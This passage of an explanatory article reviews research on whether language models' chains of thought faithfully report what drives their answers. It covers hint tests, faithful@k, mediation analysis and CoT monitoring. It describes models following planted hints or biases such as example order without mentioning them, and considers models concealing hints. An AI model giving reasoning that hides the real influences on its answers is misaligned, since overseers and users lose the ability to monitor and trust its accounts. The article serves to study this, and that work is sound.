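In the other test, the model's weights were altered so that it unlearned one step of the chain, and the model then answered without written reasoning. A chain passed if unlearning at least one of its steps changed the answer. At least half of Llama-3.2-3B's testable chains passed on every set of questions. For Gemma-3-4B, the share that passed with the professor's hint ranged from 0% to 34%.

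These results show that a chain can omit the hint and still contain something that affects the answer. They don't show that the rest of the chain is accurate, since one influential step is enough to pass the unlearning test. The two tests also cover nearly opposite cases, because a chain passes the first if the model can't reach the answer without it, while the second can be run only when the model gives the same answer without it.

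Neither test checks for missing causes. They check whether the text has any connection with the decision, while the hint test checks whether the text mentions a particular cause. A chain can therefore fail the hint test and pass the other two without contradiction.

### The chance that one chain mentions the hint

If a model omits the hint only because its explanations are short, giving it more room should help. Zaman and Srivastava test this with a measure they call *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. They sample many chains for a question and keep the n chains that end in the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, then

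faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that all k chains come from those that don't mention the hint.

Suppose 20 chains end in the hinted answer and 2 of them mention the hint. A reader who picks one of these chains at random has a 10% chance of seeing a mention. The chance is 37% with 4 chains and 97% with 16.

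With the professor's hint, faithful@16 came close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the tag and the squares, the measure hardly rose for any model. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's hint is incompleteness, but that models fail to mention the other two hints however much they write.

Zaman and Srivastava describe the 90% as the effect of a larger token budget, but they sampled more chains rather than longer ones. If a model mentioned the hint in about 13% of its chains on every question, at least one of 16 chains would mention it about 90% of the time. A user who read only one chain would then see no mention of the hint about 87% of the time.

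The measure also rises whenever a model mentions the hint on some attempts and not on others, whatever the reason. A model that concealed the hint in 87% of its chains would produce the same curve as one that omitted it from 87% for lack of space. The result shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but not that lack of space explains why it usually doesn't.

Evidence on whether longer reasoning mentions hints more often is mixed. Zaman and Srivastava cite Chua and Evans (2025), who found that models trained to reason at length mention hints more often. But in Chen, Benton and colleagues' study, the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Among Young's models, OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens. That is enough room to mention a hint, but OLMo-3-7B scored 56.9%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens.

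Whether the model needs to write something down may matter more. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) compared simple hints with hints that required a calculation. One hint of the second kind gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its position in the alphabet, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

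All 11 models followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would predict. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. It was at most 5 points for hints that needed a calculation, and models that used such a hint generally showed their working. We should therefore least expect a model to mention influences that require no working, such as the order of the examples.

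### Hints that work through the reasoning

A hint the model doesn't mention may affect the answer directly, or it may change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separate these two effects with *causal mediation analysis*, combining the prompt from one run with the chain of thought from another.

Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees the question x and the chain c. Let x′ be the question with the hint added, and c′ the chain that the model writes after seeing it. The two effects are averages over many questions of

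direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

For example, suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Using the new chain without the hint raises it to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect, which runs through the reasoning, was clearly above zero for every model and set of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally the larger of the two with the metadata tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. So the reasoning influenced the answer even when it didn't mention the hint.

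*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this might happen. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and the hint can bias them one by one. The resulting reasoning looks plausible, and a reader may find no logical errors in it.

The indirect effect doesn't show that the chain contains the model's real reasons, though. A model might settle on B because of the hint, write a case for B, and then become more confident in B because that case is in its context. Some chains also include the answer, and the words "the answer is B" will raise the probability of B regardless of the argument before them.

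*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the written text, and unfaithful if the prompt can affect the answer without going through that text. By that standard, the black squares reduced faithfulness less than the metadata tag did, even though someone who read the chains would have learned almost nothing about the squares.

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint is not enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, and their experiments support this. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

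### When the order of the examples matters

Suppose a model sees the three lists from the opening task in their original order, states "take the first item" and answers 4 for [4,2,9]. When [6,3,7] is moved to the front, the same model answers 2. The order carries no information about the rule, but it changed the answer, and the model didn't mention the order.

Researchers who rely on hint tests would call the statement unfaithful. The order made the difference between 4 and 2, and a user who read only "take the first item" would not know how easily the answer could change.

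Zaman and Srivastava's argument suggests instead that leaving out the order doesn't make the stated hypothesis unfaithful. If the model did take the first item of [4,2,9], its statement correctly describes how it got 4. The order only helps explain how the model came by the rule, and that explanation could go on indefinitely, since different training data or a differently worded prompt might also have changed the answer.

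It would help to know what the model states when [6,3,7] comes first. If it states "take the first item if it is greater than five, and otherwise the smallest", its answer of 2 follows from the new rule, and the order may have affected the answer only by changing the rule. If it still states "take the first item" but answers 2, the rule can't explain the answer, so the problem with the statement is more than an omission.

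Mediation analysis could settle which of these is happening. We would show the examples in the new order but insert the original rule, "take the first item", before the model answers. If the model answers 4, the order affects its answer through the rule. If it answers 2, the order affects its answer directly.

The omission also matters more if it makes the stated rule fail on new lists. With the examples in a fixed order, "take the first item" might predict every answer the model gives. But if a model takes the first item and discards any result above nine, that rule will be wrong about [12,3,5]. Even someone who accepts incomplete explanations should object to that omission, because the rule is meant to cover all lists.

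The black squares are closer to this second kind of omission. The rule "choose the marked option" fits all four example questions, just as "choose the first option" fits the examples in Turpin and colleagues' reordered prompts. When a model follows such a rule but explains its answer with facts about the question, a reader can't predict what it will do when the mark moves to another option.

### What the statement is for

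A user who wants to check or edit a rule needs an accurate statement of it, including any step that changes the output, such as discarding results above nine. Knowing that the order of the examples led the model to the rule wouldn't help them much.

Someone looking for a hidden influence needs an explanation that includes all the influences that matter. An examiner may want to know whether a model copied a leaked answer key, and an employer may want to know whether an applicant's sex affected a decision. An accurate account of the applicant's qualifications doesn't help the employer if it leaves out the effect of sex. If a model mentions an influence, that is useful evidence, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that there was no influence.

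METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues for a standard between the two. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thinks most safety work doesn't require a record of every step. It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for hard tasks, and judging it by whether it contains enough for developers to monitor the model in practice. This standard suits complicated plans, which a model probably has to write down, better than simple biases.

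Investigators who already suspect a particular influence can test for it without relying on what the model states. They can reorder the examples or change the applicant's sex and see whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava also point to Karvonen and Marks (2025), who reduced racial and gender bias in a model's hiring decisions by removing demographic information from its internal activity.

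A complete explanation would be most valuable for influences that nobody has thought of. Hint tests can't show whether an explanation includes those influences, because they only cover hints that researchers planted.
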